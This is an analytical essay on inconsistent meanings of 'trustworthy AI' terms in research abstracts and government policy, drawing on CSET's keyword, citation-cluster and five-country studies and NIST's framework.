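# The Inigo Montoya Problem: Inconsistent Meanings of "Trustworthy AI" in Research and Policy

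## The vocabulary of trustworthy AI before June 2023

Governments and international bodies use the label "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence with certain desirable properties, such as reliability, safety, security and fairness, though their lists differ somewhat. Researchers use the same words in their papers. An official who wants to know how much work scientists are doing on AI safety might search a database of AI papers for the word "safety". The results would include "Detection Algorithm of Safety Helmet Wearing Based on Deep Learning". Judging by its title, this paper is about software that checks whether people are wearing helmets, not about whether AI systems are safe, but the official's count would still include it.

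The helmet paper is a real publication that *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) gives as one of its samples. The three worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that studies technology policy, and published their report in June 2023. They argue that policymakers and AI researchers may be using the same key terms with different meanings. The title refers to *The Princess Bride*, a novel and film in which Vizzini keeps crying "inconceivable" at things that have just happened. His hired swordsman, Inigo Montoya, finally tells him, "I do not think it means what you think it means."

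Probasco and colleagues state their thesis both tentatively and as fact. In their summary, they call it a "possibility" that the two groups are talking past each other, "at least in the published literature". A few pages later, they write that the two communities "are ascribing different meanings to the same term". The tentative version is preferable because the study was meant to find out whether the thesis is true.

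A helmet engineer and a regulator may agree that safety means people not getting hurt, but have the safety of different things in mind. This also differs slightly from Vizzini's mistake. An agreed dictionary would help when a word has two meanings, but not when people apply the same meaning to different things.

### Why an official would count papers

Probasco and colleagues suggest that knowing where researchers concentrate their efforts could guide funding and investment, and could show what different institutions or countries are working on. A government can then support a neglected subject or use progress that others have already funded.

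The other reason concerns writing rules that people can follow. A statement that AI should respect privacy gives developers little to act on without standards and techniques for doing so. Techniques for protecting privacy exist, ranging from anonymising records to federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting the data in one place. Probasco and colleagues argue that privacy policy should develop together with such methods. Bias is harder to write rules for because data scientists are still debating which biases lead to discrimination. Officials have voiced concern about bias, but legislators who demand an unbiased system should know that this debate is unsettled.

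Nobody can read the whole research literature to settle such questions, so a search term has to represent the subject. Whether a term can represent it depends on where the term came from and who defined it.

### The lists of 2019

Much of the shared vocabulary dates from the spring of 2019. On 8 April the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed, presented its guidelines. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements:

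- human oversight of AI, and respect for people's ability to make their own choices
- technical robustness and safety
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

These headings are broad. "Technical robustness and safety" alone covers resilience, security, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The group tried to make the requirements usable by turning them into a checklist in July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations, so that developers could assess their own systems.

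The first set of AI principles agreed between governments followed the European guidelines by six weeks. The OECD (2019), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, announced on 22 May that its 36 members and six other countries had signed up to principles meant to make AI systems "robust, safe, fair and trustworthy". The *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) comprise five principles about values and five recommendations to governments. In June, G20 leaders welcomed a version drawn from them, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This brought the vocabulary to governments outside the OECD, including China's.

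Companies, professional societies and campaign groups were also writing lists. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, collected 84 documents, including the European group's. Of these, 88% had appeared after 2016. The United States had produced 20 and the United Kingdom 14, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

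Jobin and colleagues reported a convergence on five principles, in the sense that more than half of the 84 documents mentioned each one. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty not to do harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. None of the principles appeared in all 84, and trust itself appeared in only 28.

The counts look a little less impressive given that the researchers grouped related words under common headings. A document counted towards "transparency" if it mentioned explainability, interpretability, understandability, disclosure or plain communication. "Justice and fairness" included consistency, accessibility, the absence of bias and the right to a remedy. This is a sensible way to map a field, but some of the agreement results from the grouping. Two documents can both count towards transparency even if one recommends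 that companies publish source code and the other recommends a notice telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

In the same survey, Jobin and colleagues found that documents with shared headings diverged on how to interpret a principle, why it matters, whom or what it applies to, and how to put it into practice. Issuers calling for transparency wanted very different things disclosed, including source code, the use of data, the limits of a system and investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Many documents called for "responsible AI", but few defined responsibility, and they assigned it variously to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some issuers wanted to build public trust in AI, while one warned against trusting it too much.

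All of this disagreement was among the guidelines themselves, not between guidelines and research papers. Anyone comparing researchers' usage of a word with "the policy meaning" therefore first had to choose which guideline's meaning to use.

### The NIST framework

Probasco and colleagues took their terms for trustworthy AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, because it had consulted widely with both technical people and policymakers. Congress had called for the work in a 2020 law, and NIST published the result, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), on 26 January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations in any industry that design, build, deploy or use AI. NIST began with a formal request for information, then held three workshops and published a concept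 paper and two drafts. The work took 18 months and, by NIST's count, drew about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

Most of the framework is about managing risk. The vocabulary sits in its third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which sorts the characteristics of a trustworthy system into seven groups:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
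- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and connects accountability and transparency to all of them. The characteristics can conflict (a more accurate model may be harder to interpret), and NIST lets the people in each setting decide which matter most rather than using the list as a checklist.

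The framework defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required" for a set period under stated conditions, without failing. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody planned for. A program that finds tumours in scans is reliable if it works day after day in the hospital whose scans it was trained on. It is also robust if it still works at another hospital with a different scanner.

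A safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" under defined conditions. A secure system can "maintain confidentiality, integrity, and availability" by preventing unauthorized access. A resilient system withstands unexpected events, or at least fails gracefully. NIST treats resilience as part of security, which also includes avoiding attacks and defending against them.

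The three terms about understanding a system, transparency, explainability and interpretability, are the easiest to mix up. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs "is available to individuals interacting with such a system", whether or not they realise they are interacting with it. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability is the meaning of the output, given what the system is for. In NIST's account, transparency answers what happened, explainability answers how, and interpretability answers why. If a bank's model turns down a loan, transparency means the applicant can learn that a model made the decision and what data went into it. An explanation describes how the model turned the data into a score, and an interpretation tells the applicant what the score means for somebody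 who wants to borrow money.

NIST defines other terms less precisely. It uses the term "harmful bias" because bias "is not always a negative phenomenon", and it acknowledges that ideas of fairness differ between cultures. NIST doesn't define accountability in the chapter, but only notes that it "presupposes transparency" and gives some advice on practice, so it is hard to judge whether a researcher is using the word as NIST does.

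### Borrowed definitions

NIST quotes its definitions of reliability, robustness, safety and accuracy from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness*, a short vocabulary that the two international standards bodies published in July 2022, and adapts its account of resilience from the same source. NIST cites no ISO source for its definitions of security, transparency, explainability and interpretability. It could not have borrowed the last two from the vocabulary, whose list of characteristics has no entry for explainability, interpretability or fairness.

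The ISO vocabulary covers information technology in general, and AI is just one of the fields its introduction mentions. Its definition of reliability therefore refers to "an item", which could be a pump or a neural network. A paper about using AI to make pumps more reliable can use the word exactly as defined without being about trustworthy AI, the same problem as in the helmet example. The surrounding framework connects these terms to AI, but a keyword search doesn't take that framework into account.

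NIST's drafts also show how recently the wording had settled. The initial draft, of March 2022, called a model reliable if it "consistently generates the same results, within the bounds of acceptable statistical error". In this statistical sense, a consistently wrong model would count as reliable. The draft defined robustness as low sensitivity to uncontrollable factors and treated resilience and security as a single item. By the second draft, in August, the ISO vocabulary had been published and NIST had adopted its wording, which defines reliability as doing the job without failing. The second draft's definition of safety also ruled out "physical or psychological harm", a phrase that is missing from the final text, although "health" may well cover some of the same ground. A researcher who used "reliable" in the statistical sense in 2021 was using it much as NIST did the following spring.

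### The mapping NIST left out

Both drafts included a chart that matched NIST's terms with those in other official documents: the OECD's recommendation, the European Union's AI Act (then still a proposal) and Executive Order 13960, a US order on federal agencies' use of AI. NIST's second draft gave these counterparts for four of its seven groups.

| NIST, second draft | Valid and reliable | Safe | Fair and bias is managed | Privacy-enhanced |
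|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Robustness | Safety | Human-centered values and fairness | Human values; respect for human rights |
| EU AI Act (proposed) | Technical robustness | Safety | Non-discrimination; diversity and fairness; data governance | Privacy; data governance |
| Executive Order 13960 | Accurate, reliable, and effective (and two further phrases) | Safe | Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values | The same phrase as for fairness |

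Safety matches clearly, at least as a word, but the other terms match less well. NIST's "valid and reliable" is paired with the OECD's "robustness", though NIST defines reliability and robustness as different things. The order's phrase about the nation's values is paired with both fairness and privacy, and in the full chart also with transparency and accountability.

The final framework has no such chart, but NIST issued a version of it as a separate two-page "crosswalk", which NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* dates to 26 January 2023, the day the framework came out. NIST marked the crosswalk "Draft for Comment" and added a column for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document. Someone who read only the framework would see NIST's terms without their foreign counterparts, and the choice of terms affects search results. An official who searches for the OECD's term "robustness"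 will miss papers that use only "reliability", even though NIST had listed the two words side by side as equivalents.

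## June 2023: how researchers used the words

Probasco and colleagues first ran the same kind of word search as the official in the helmet example, but on millions of papers. They then read a small share of the results to see what researchers meant by the words.

### From 184 million documents to 650

The papers came from a collection that CSET had merged from six databases: arXiv, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, Papers With Code, Web of Science and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure. Many papers appear in more than one database. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), a later paper by the same three researchers on the same data, describes how they removed the duplicates. They merged records if at least three of six features matched (identifier, citations, abstract, author names, title and year), then compared the remaining titles and abstracts for near matches.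 This left about 184 million documents on all subjects.

CSET's classifier, a program that sorts papers into AI and non-AI, picked 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, explain that they trained it on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers and tag them by subject. A paper counted as AI if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, computer vision, language processing, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. The classifier learned to predict from a title and abstract whether a paper would have such a tag, so CSET could also use it on papers from elsewhere. In a test on other arXiv papers, 83% of the papers it picked had one of the tags, and it found 85% of all the papers that did. For comparison, Dunham and colleagues tried a list of 100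 search terms, which found only 43%.

The error rate for the merged collection is unknown because most of its papers have no expert labels. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reports that a newer version of the classifier identified 81% of papers from leading AI conferences as AI. The papers it missed include "Differentially Private Data Release for Data Mining" and "Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference", whose titles suggest they belong in a count of privacy or bias research.

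Probasco and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of the AI papers for 13 keywords. They took the terms from the NIST framework but dropped "valid" and "accurate", since nearly every AI paper aims for valid or accurate results. For example, one hit for "accurate" was a paper on predicting house prices. They added "trust", NIST's overarching theme. They found at least one keyword in 322,209 papers, or 14% of the total, and the number of such papers had grown faster since 2016 than AI research as a whole.

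Razin and Alexander (2024) misstate these figures in *Developing AI Trust*, an article for people who test military systems. They write that 14% of 322,000 AI papers contain a trust-related keyword, which would be about 45,000 papers, a seventh of the real number.

For each keyword, Probasco and colleagues then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021, 650 papers in all, and compared how they used the word with how the NIST framework used it. The framework was the only policy document in the comparison.

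### Results for each term

Researchers mostly used most of the terms as NIST does. The exceptions are safety, security and bias.

| Term | In line with NIST | Other uses and remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half | About a third: AI that makes something else more reliable |
| Robustness | Most | Often a score for comparing one method with another |
| Safety | About half | About half: AI that makes an existing process or technology safer |
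| Security | The remainder, about 17 of 50 | About half: AI applied to security problems; 8 of 50: passing mentions, such as food security |
| Resilience | Two-thirds | About a third: AI that makes something else more resilient |
| Bias | About a third, on racial or gender bias and remedies for it | Nearly two-thirds: technical senses |
| Explainability | Most, usually within the phrase "explainable AI" | Some researchers treat it as a synonym of interpretability |
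| Interpretability | Most, on the outputs of deep learning classifiers | Some researchers treat it as a synonym of explainability |
| Privacy | The vast majority | Mostly about federated learning |
| Trust | The ten papers with no other keyword | 40 of 50 also contained another keyword, often privacy, security or explainability |
| Fairness | Most | Several conceptions of fairness, including purely technical ones |
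| Transparency | Most | More than two-thirds also contained another keyword |
| Accountability | Generally | Most discussed the concept and proposed no method |

An abstract could fairly easily count as being in line with NIST. Probasco and colleagues included abstracts with phrases such as "our method produces reliable results", which use the word correctly but may not address how to make AI reliable. The privacy papers were much closer to what an official would hope to find. Most proposed ways to protect data, a third of them for internet-connected devices and slightly fewer for medicine.

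Researchers and policymakers use "accountability" in the same sense, though NIST leaves it undefined. Toney-Wails and colleagues counted 276 papers from 2021 that mentioned it, the fewest for any keyword. Most of the 50 they read studied what accountability is or why it matters, and offered few techniques that an official could write into a rule.

### Why the uses differ

In most of the mismatches in reliability, safety, security and resilience, researchers used the word in the same sense but applied it to something other than the AI itself. They used AI to make tunnel-boring machines more reliable, to protect networks from hackers and to monitor pigs for signs of resilience. As with the helmets, an official has to read enough of each paper to find out what the word is applied to.

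It isn't always clear whether a term describes AI or something else. About a third of the 50 safety papers were about using AI to make autonomous vehicles safer. A self-driving car is partly an AI system, so such a paper could be about road safety, AI safety or both. Probasco and colleagues don't say how they sorted these papers. If all of these papers were in the non-AI half, moving them out would shrink that half from about 25 papers to about 8. The team's example of "the reliability of COVID-19 detection" is also ambiguous if an AI system does the detecting.

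In machine learning, "bias" has two technical meanings that have nothing to do with discrimination. The first is inductive bias, the assumptions a learning program needs to choose among the countless rules that fit any set of examples. An image classifier may assume, for instance, that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another corner of the photo. Programs can't learn without such assumptions, so a law against inductive bias, taken literally, would ban machine learning. The second meaning appears in the phrase "weights and biases". An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias.

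Probasco and colleagues seem generous in treating the technical uses as compatible with NIST, which accepts that bias isn't always bad. NIST names three categories of bias for organisations to manage: systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human-cognitive bias. The second covers systematic errors, often from unrepresentative samples. Inductive bias is in none of the three, so nearly two-thirds of the 50 bias papers are irrelevant to anyone searching for work on unfair treatment.

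NIST uses "explainability" to refer to a system's mechanism and "interpretability" to refer to what its output means. Probasco and colleagues note that Amazon's definitions are nearly the reverse. *Model transparency*, part of the white paper they cite from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, recommends "interpretable algorithms" to companies that must show a regulator how a model works, and advises business leaders to have technicians "explain the model in human terms". AWS has since archived the white paper. If a regulator using NIST's definitions asked for an explanation of a lending model, a bank using Amazon's might send a plain-language account and leave out the mechanism. In 2021, some researchers were using the two words interchangeably.

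Some of the fairness papers tied fairness closely to discrimination, some went beyond discrimination, and others compared definitions. The disagreement is partly about values. One lender may think it fair to approve the same share of applicants from every group, and another to apply the same credit threshold to everyone. Both know what "fair" means in ordinary English, and a standards body that picked one conception would be trying to settle a moral question. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions at George Washington University, similarly argues that people lack an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" because they hold different worldviews, not because of a technical gap.

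### How large the miscount could be

Toney-Wails and colleagues counted 14,812 AI papers from 2021 that mentioned reliability, more than for any other keyword. Of the 50 papers that the team read, a third concerned the reliability of something other than AI. If the same share holds for all 14,812, an official who used that total as a count of papers about reliable AI would include about 4,900 that don't belong.

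That estimate is uncertain. A third of 50 is about 17 papers, or 34%. In a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 50), or about 13 percentage points either way. The true share could then plausibly be from 21% to 47%, or 3,100 to 7,000 papers.

The team chose the most cited papers, about 0.3% of the total, rather than a random sample. Surveys and general methods tend to attract citations, while a paper on one tunnel-boring machine probably doesn't, so non-AI uses may be more common among papers outside the sample. But COVID-19 research also attracted many citations in 2021, which could push the error the other way. Probasco and colleagues don't claim that their 650 papers are entirely representative, and they use them to show the range of uses.

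The 4,900 figure also covers only one kind of mistake. It leaves out papers that merely describe their own results as reliable, which an official looking for reliability research wouldn't want either.

### What conferences asked for

Probasco and colleagues also looked at calls for papers, in which conference organisers list the subjects they want. They covered 11 leading AI conferences from 2019 to 2023. By their count, the number of conferences whose calls mentioned fairness rose from 0 to 6, as did the number mentioning accountability. Transparency and interpretability rose from 0 to 5, and privacy from 5 to 8. Safety and bias reached only 2, and no call mentioned reliability or resilience.

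Some of the growth since 2019 may be an artefact, because several conferences had no such guidance for some years, particularly 2019. From 2020 to 2023, the number of conferences that included fairness rose from four to six, a smaller increase. The counts are also a little uncertain, since the wording that Probasco and colleagues quote from the 2023 calls includes fairness at seven conferences, not six. The trend is clearer at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which makes authors choose from a fixed list of keywords. The list had two of the NIST terms in 2019 and ten in 2021, and in 2023 the conference added a track on "Safe and Robust AI".

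Reliability is the most frequent keyword in abstracts but doesn't appear in the conferences' calls for papers, which often mention fairness and accountability, two terms that are rare in abstracts. This is probably because researchers in every field report whether their results are reliable, whereas organisers list fairness when they want papers about it. Officials may therefore learn more from the calls than from abstracts about which topics researchers recognise as subjects of research.

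Probasco and colleagues judged that every call used the terms consistently with NIST's definitions. The calls are weaker evidence than the abstracts because they often only list terms, such as "fairness, accountability, transparency", which gives little to compare with those definitions.

### Weak points

The summary of the CSET report doesn't always match its findings. In it, Probasco and colleagues write that researchers are "evenly split" between the two uses of bias, though the split they found was nearly two-thirds to one-third. They also write that most of the abstracts on reliability, safety, security and resilience fit NIST's definitions, but the share was only about half for safety and about a third at most for security. Toney-Wails and colleagues later described the security papers that fit as the "remaining few". CSET's one-page version, *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for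 Trustworthy AI*, repeats both errors. A month later, Toney and Probasco (2023) wrote in *Who Cares About Trust?* that the safety and security papers had tended towards uses unrelated to policy concerns, which is closer to the detailed findings.

Sorting abstracts takes judgement, as with the self-driving cars, but Probasco and colleagues published no rules for borderline cases and no figure for how often two readers agreed. They reported most results in phrases such as "roughly half" or "the vast majority", so nobody can check them paper by paper. They also read only titles and abstracts, where researchers promote their work, and a paper may discuss safety at length without mentioning it in either.

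The search was in English. Researchers around the world publish in English, but 98.5% of the papers in the Chinese database are in Chinese. The study therefore covers hardly any of that database and can't show how researchers use the corresponding Chinese words.

The papers date from 2021 at the latest, before ChatGPT and before NIST published its framework in January 2023. Researchers who used the words differently from NIST therefore weren't ignoring its definitions. Where their usage matches, NIST may have been following researchers, whom it had consulted.

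### The advice to policymakers

Probasco and colleagues warn that tracking research through keywords "can be misleading", and that their counts show how often words appear, not how many papers are about trustworthy AI. They are also careful about words that appear together. Toney-Wails and colleagues found both privacy and security in 2,621 abstracts. The overlap may reflect a real connection between the subjects, but the team notes that it could also come from how common the words are, or from researchers confusing them.

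CSET's one-page summary recommends that policymakers learn how and why technologists use the terms, and follow the patterns in papers and conference calls. This is sensible if someone also reads a sample of the papers each time, because a rising count could reflect more research on safe AI or more papers about helmet detectors. In the full report, Probasco and colleagues go further and conclude that policymakers and researchers "must share the same terminology". That would help with explainability and interpretability, and perhaps with bias, if everyone wrote "harmful bias" when they meant it. It would do little for reliability or safety, because policymakers and researchers already agree on what those terms mean.

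Probasco and colleagues show that researchers use the words in different ways, and they infer that officials could draw wrong conclusions as a result. But they give no example of a grant, standard or law that went wrong because an official misunderstood one of the words.

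## July 2023 to 2026: research clusters, five governments and later measurements

A search for "safety" returns papers on helmet detectors and misses papers on safe AI that use other words. In July 2023 Toney and Probasco tried to avoid both problems by looking at which papers cite one another. Researchers mostly cite work on the same problem, so citations can connect papers that use different terms for it.

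### Finding research through citations

CSET's Map of Science sorts papers on all subjects into more than 120,000 research clusters, which are groups of papers linked by citations. Toney and Probasco located the 322,209 keyword papers on this map. They kept a cluster if at least 25% of its papers contained a keyword, a threshold they based on earlier CSET work on locating AI research.

Eighteen clusters passed, with 25% to 52% of their papers using at least one of the 13 keywords in the title or abstract. In nearly all of these clusters, at least half the papers use none, so a keyword search would miss those papers. Six clusters concern adversarial attacks, which are attempts to fool an AI system or corrupt its training, and another concerns federated learning. Neither name contains a keyword, though adversarial attacks are central to security and robustness, and federated learning is central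 to privacy.

Toney and Probasco were wary of clusters in which "safety" or "security" was the most frequent keyword, because both words had often matched irrelevant papers in the earlier reading. They checked the most referenced papers in these clusters and found them relevant. The safety papers were about testing deep learning systems. The five security clusters covered backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), attacks on face recognition, and robot security.

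This is probably because the irrelevant papers scatter. A paper on food security cites agronomy and one on helmets cites work on building sites, so each is grouped with papers that rarely use the keywords. But the method doesn't guarantee this. If enough helmet papers cited one another, they would form their own cluster, which would easily pass the threshold because most of its papers would mention safety.

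The list is also sensitive to the threshold. Going by the percentages that Toney and Probasco list, a 30% cut-off would have left 12 clusters instead of 18. The six excluded would have included differential privacy, a leading technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data. None of the 18 clusters has accountability, transparency, resilience or trust as its most frequent keyword, so the list is of little help to an official interested in accountability.

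Toney and Probasco also counted the clusters in which each keyword appeared. Reliability appeared in 15,103, safety in 9,120 and robustness in 8,758, compared with 1,802 for explainability, 958 for fairness and 608 for accountability. They conclude that the widespread words are ordinary measures of quality across AI research, while the others may be subjects that particular groups of researchers study. The counts alone don't prove this, because a more common word would appear in more clusters anyway. Better evidence is that reliability, the most common keyword, leads at most one of the 18 clusters, while fairness leads one despite being rare.

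### Five governments compared

Both studies took their keywords from a single American framework. Probasco and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, published in October, asked whether governments agree with one another. They started with American allies and kept those that were among the 15 biggest investors in AI and had published high-level guidance defining ethical terms, which left nine countries. From these they picked five for geographic spread: Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

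For each country, they chose the documents most likely to shape later policy, preferably from the highest executive body. Australia's principles and Japan's guidelines are voluntary, Canada's directive binds government departments, and the British documents are a data regulator's detailed advice on how to follow the law. For the United States, they used Executive Order 13960 and a White House memorandum on regulating AI, not the NIST framework.

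All five countries' documents included six principles: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. To see how far the agreement goes, suppose a company sells software for deciding disability benefit claims to an agency in each country, and the software rejects someone's claim.

| Country | Who gets an explanation | What the explanation covers | Who answers for harm |
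|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Users, creators, legal representatives and the public | The result | People overseeing the system; the claimant can challenge the decision and may get compensation |
| Canada | The claimant | The use of AI, how the system works, its training data and the result | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or a named delegate |
| Japan | Depends on the case | The result | Those able to reduce the harm |
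| United Kingdom | The claimant, staff who rely on the system, and auditors | The use of AI, the system's logic and the result | Data protection officers, for data risks; the claimant can challenge the decision |
| United States | The claimant and "others, as appropriate" | How the system works and the result | A human, but with no process for naming one |

In Canada, a claimant's protections also depend on the stakes. The government sorts automated decisions into four levels, from those with brief and reversible effects to those with permanent ones. At the lowest level, the agency needn't disclose that it used AI. At the top two, a person must be able to intervene. Canada also treats fairness as procedural, entitling the claimant to an impartial decision-maker, a hearing, reasons and no undue delay. In Britain, the claimant should be able to discuss the decision with "a competent human being",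 and the agency should consider whether children and other vulnerable people could understand its explanation.

Outside this example, only the American documents mention intellectual property in connection with privacy, and only the British ones tell developers to keep personal data to a minimum. Australia, the UK and the US mention attacks on AI systems, while Canada and Japan don't. Only Japan lists characteristics, such as age, gender and race, on which a system must not discriminate.

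Some of these differences probably come from the choice of documents. Probasco and Curlee's summary table has 18 rows, one for each specific principle. The UK has a mark in 14 of them, and the other four countries have marks in between seven and nine. Probasco and Curlee acknowledge that the British guidance is far more detailed than the rest, and a detailed manual will cover more points than a page of principles. A blank cell means that the selected documents don't mention a principle in that context, not that the government rejects it.

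At least one blank in the table looks like a mistake. The table marks only Japan and the UK as giving the affected person a role in accountability, but in the text Probasco and Curlee also include Australia and single it out for timely redress and possible compensation. The text is probably right because it is more specific. CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* reprints the table with the same gap, so anyone who relied on the summary would miss Australia, which has the strongest wording on compensation.

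### Why small differences might grow

Probasco and Curlee don't think the five governments disagree much. They worry about the next stage, when officials turn the principles into detailed guidance and then regulations. A vague difference over who should get an explanation could become five incompatible forms, making it hard for companies to sell one product in all five countries. Such differences would be easier to settle before they become law.

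This is a prediction, and Probasco and Curlee offer no case of a product that failed to cross a border for this reason. The benefits company could often satisfy every government by following the most demanding rule, for instance by giving every claimant the full Canadian explanation. That stops working when two rules conflict. Canada asks for an account of the training data, and another government might object to the same disclosure on privacy or security grounds. Probasco and Curlee mention that such conflicts are possible, and this is the most convincing part of their argument.

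They advise the United States to start with what all five countries accept, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. The five could then agree that affected people, including children and the elderly, should get explanations and have a part in accountability, and that a person able to stop a harmful system should answer for it. The balance between transparency and privacy would need longer talks. They also suggest that the US consider the UK's practical advice on explanations and the Canadian and British practice of sorting systems by their likely impact.

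Most of this advice is about duties rather than definitions. All five governments seem to agree that accountability means someone must answer for harm. They differ over who that is and what the victim can demand, and shared definitions wouldn't settle either question.

### Two kinds of fairness

As an example of a definition with practical consequences, Probasco and Curlee cite a 2016 dispute over software that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the software's developer, replied that its risk scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

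Both can be right at once. In one imaginary group of 1,000 people, 50% reoffend, and in another of the same size, 20% do. In both groups, the software flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 140 |
| All flags (70% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
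| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% |

A flag means the same thing in either group, as Northpointe would want. But a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one, which was ProPublica's complaint. In general,

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c

where p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of flags that are correct and c is the share of reoffenders whom the software catches. If v and c are the same for both groups, only p ÷ (1 − p) differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, hence the factor of four.

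The developers could equalise the false positive rates by lowering group A's to 7.5% or raising group B's to 30%. If they lowered group A's rate and kept 70% of its flags correct, the software would catch only 17.5% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 70% in group B. If they raised group B's rate, there would be 240 wrong flags beside the 140 correct ones, so only 37% of that group's flags would be correct. The conflict disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate or if the flags are never wrong. Probasco and Curlee don't mention these exceptions, though they are rare in practice.

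All of the five governments except Canada's connect fairness with avoiding discrimination. ProPublica and Northpointe could both have endorsed that principle, so it doesn't determine which kind of equality a law should require.

### "Broad agreement" in 2024

In June 2024, the three CSET researchers combined their two lines of work in a paper for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Toney-Wails and colleagues compared the ten policy documents from the five countries with the 650 abstracts the team had read. They report "broad agreement" in how the documents use the terms, and differences that are "not overwhelming". A year earlier, the team had written that policymakers and researchers attach different meanings to the same term. They had read no new abstracts since, so the milder conclusion reflects a change of judgement. It also fits the detailed results better than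 the word "problem" does.

However, "broad agreement" combines two separate comparisons. The team compared the governments' documents with one another, and the research abstracts with the NIST framework, which isn't one of the ten documents. They didn't check, for instance, whether researchers use "accountability" the way the Canadian directive does.

Toney-Wails and colleagues see a wider gap between what researchers and governments emphasize. All five governments share six principles, and four of these (accountability, transparency, fairness and explainability) are among the five rarest keywords in research. Researchers write much more often about reliability, robustness and safety. In the international comparison, robustness was mentioned only in passing, and only Australia and the US treated safety as a separate principle.

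This gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The team searched the papers for NIST's words but labelled the policy documents by hand with 19 themes of its own. Those themes included accountability and fairness but not reliability, safety or robustness. Four of the five governments do mention reliability, as Probasco and Curlee had noted.

The paper also describes the 322,209 keyword papers as "focused on trustworthy AI-related research". The team had warned against this reading in its first report, and Toney and Probasco had called the same collection "admittedly flawed". Readers who know only the 2024 paper could easily accept the inflated count that the project began by criticising.

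### Later measurements by others

Policy vocabulary has kept changing. *Tracing the Moving Target* (Deoda and Natani, 2026) collected more than 500 European Union documents from January 2018 to April 2025 that contained at least one of 15 phrases. "Trustworthy AI" was the most common, appearing in 149 documents and peaking in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. "Human-centric AI" appeared in 65 and "ethical AI" in 53, while "fair AI" and "explainable AI" were used only briefly.

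Only about 15% to 20% of the documents with "trustworthy AI" were legal acts, and the rest were reports, opinions and other preparatory papers. That share may be too high, because Deoda and Natani count proposals for directives as legal acts. The years 2020 to 2024 make up 69% of the period and account for 71% of the "trustworthy AI" documents, so the documents are spread almost evenly between those years and the earlier ones, although Deoda and Natani cite the 71% as a sign of concentrated interest. Their search, like CSET's first, counts phrases, so it can miss a law that requires fair treatment at length but doesn't contain the words "fair AI".

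The difference in emphasis may be narrowing. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that "explainability" and "reliability" became notably more common as principles in national AI strategies after 2020. "Reliability" is the term researchers favour most, and several of the documents that CSET compared date from 2019 and 2020.

Researchers don't form a single community with one usage, either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and used an AI model to score how much each paper addressed the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. The scores measure attention to the other field, not differences in what researchers mean by their terms, and a paper on a narrow technical question may have no reason to discuss the other field.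 Still, an official who consults researchers about safety may hear from only one of these groups.

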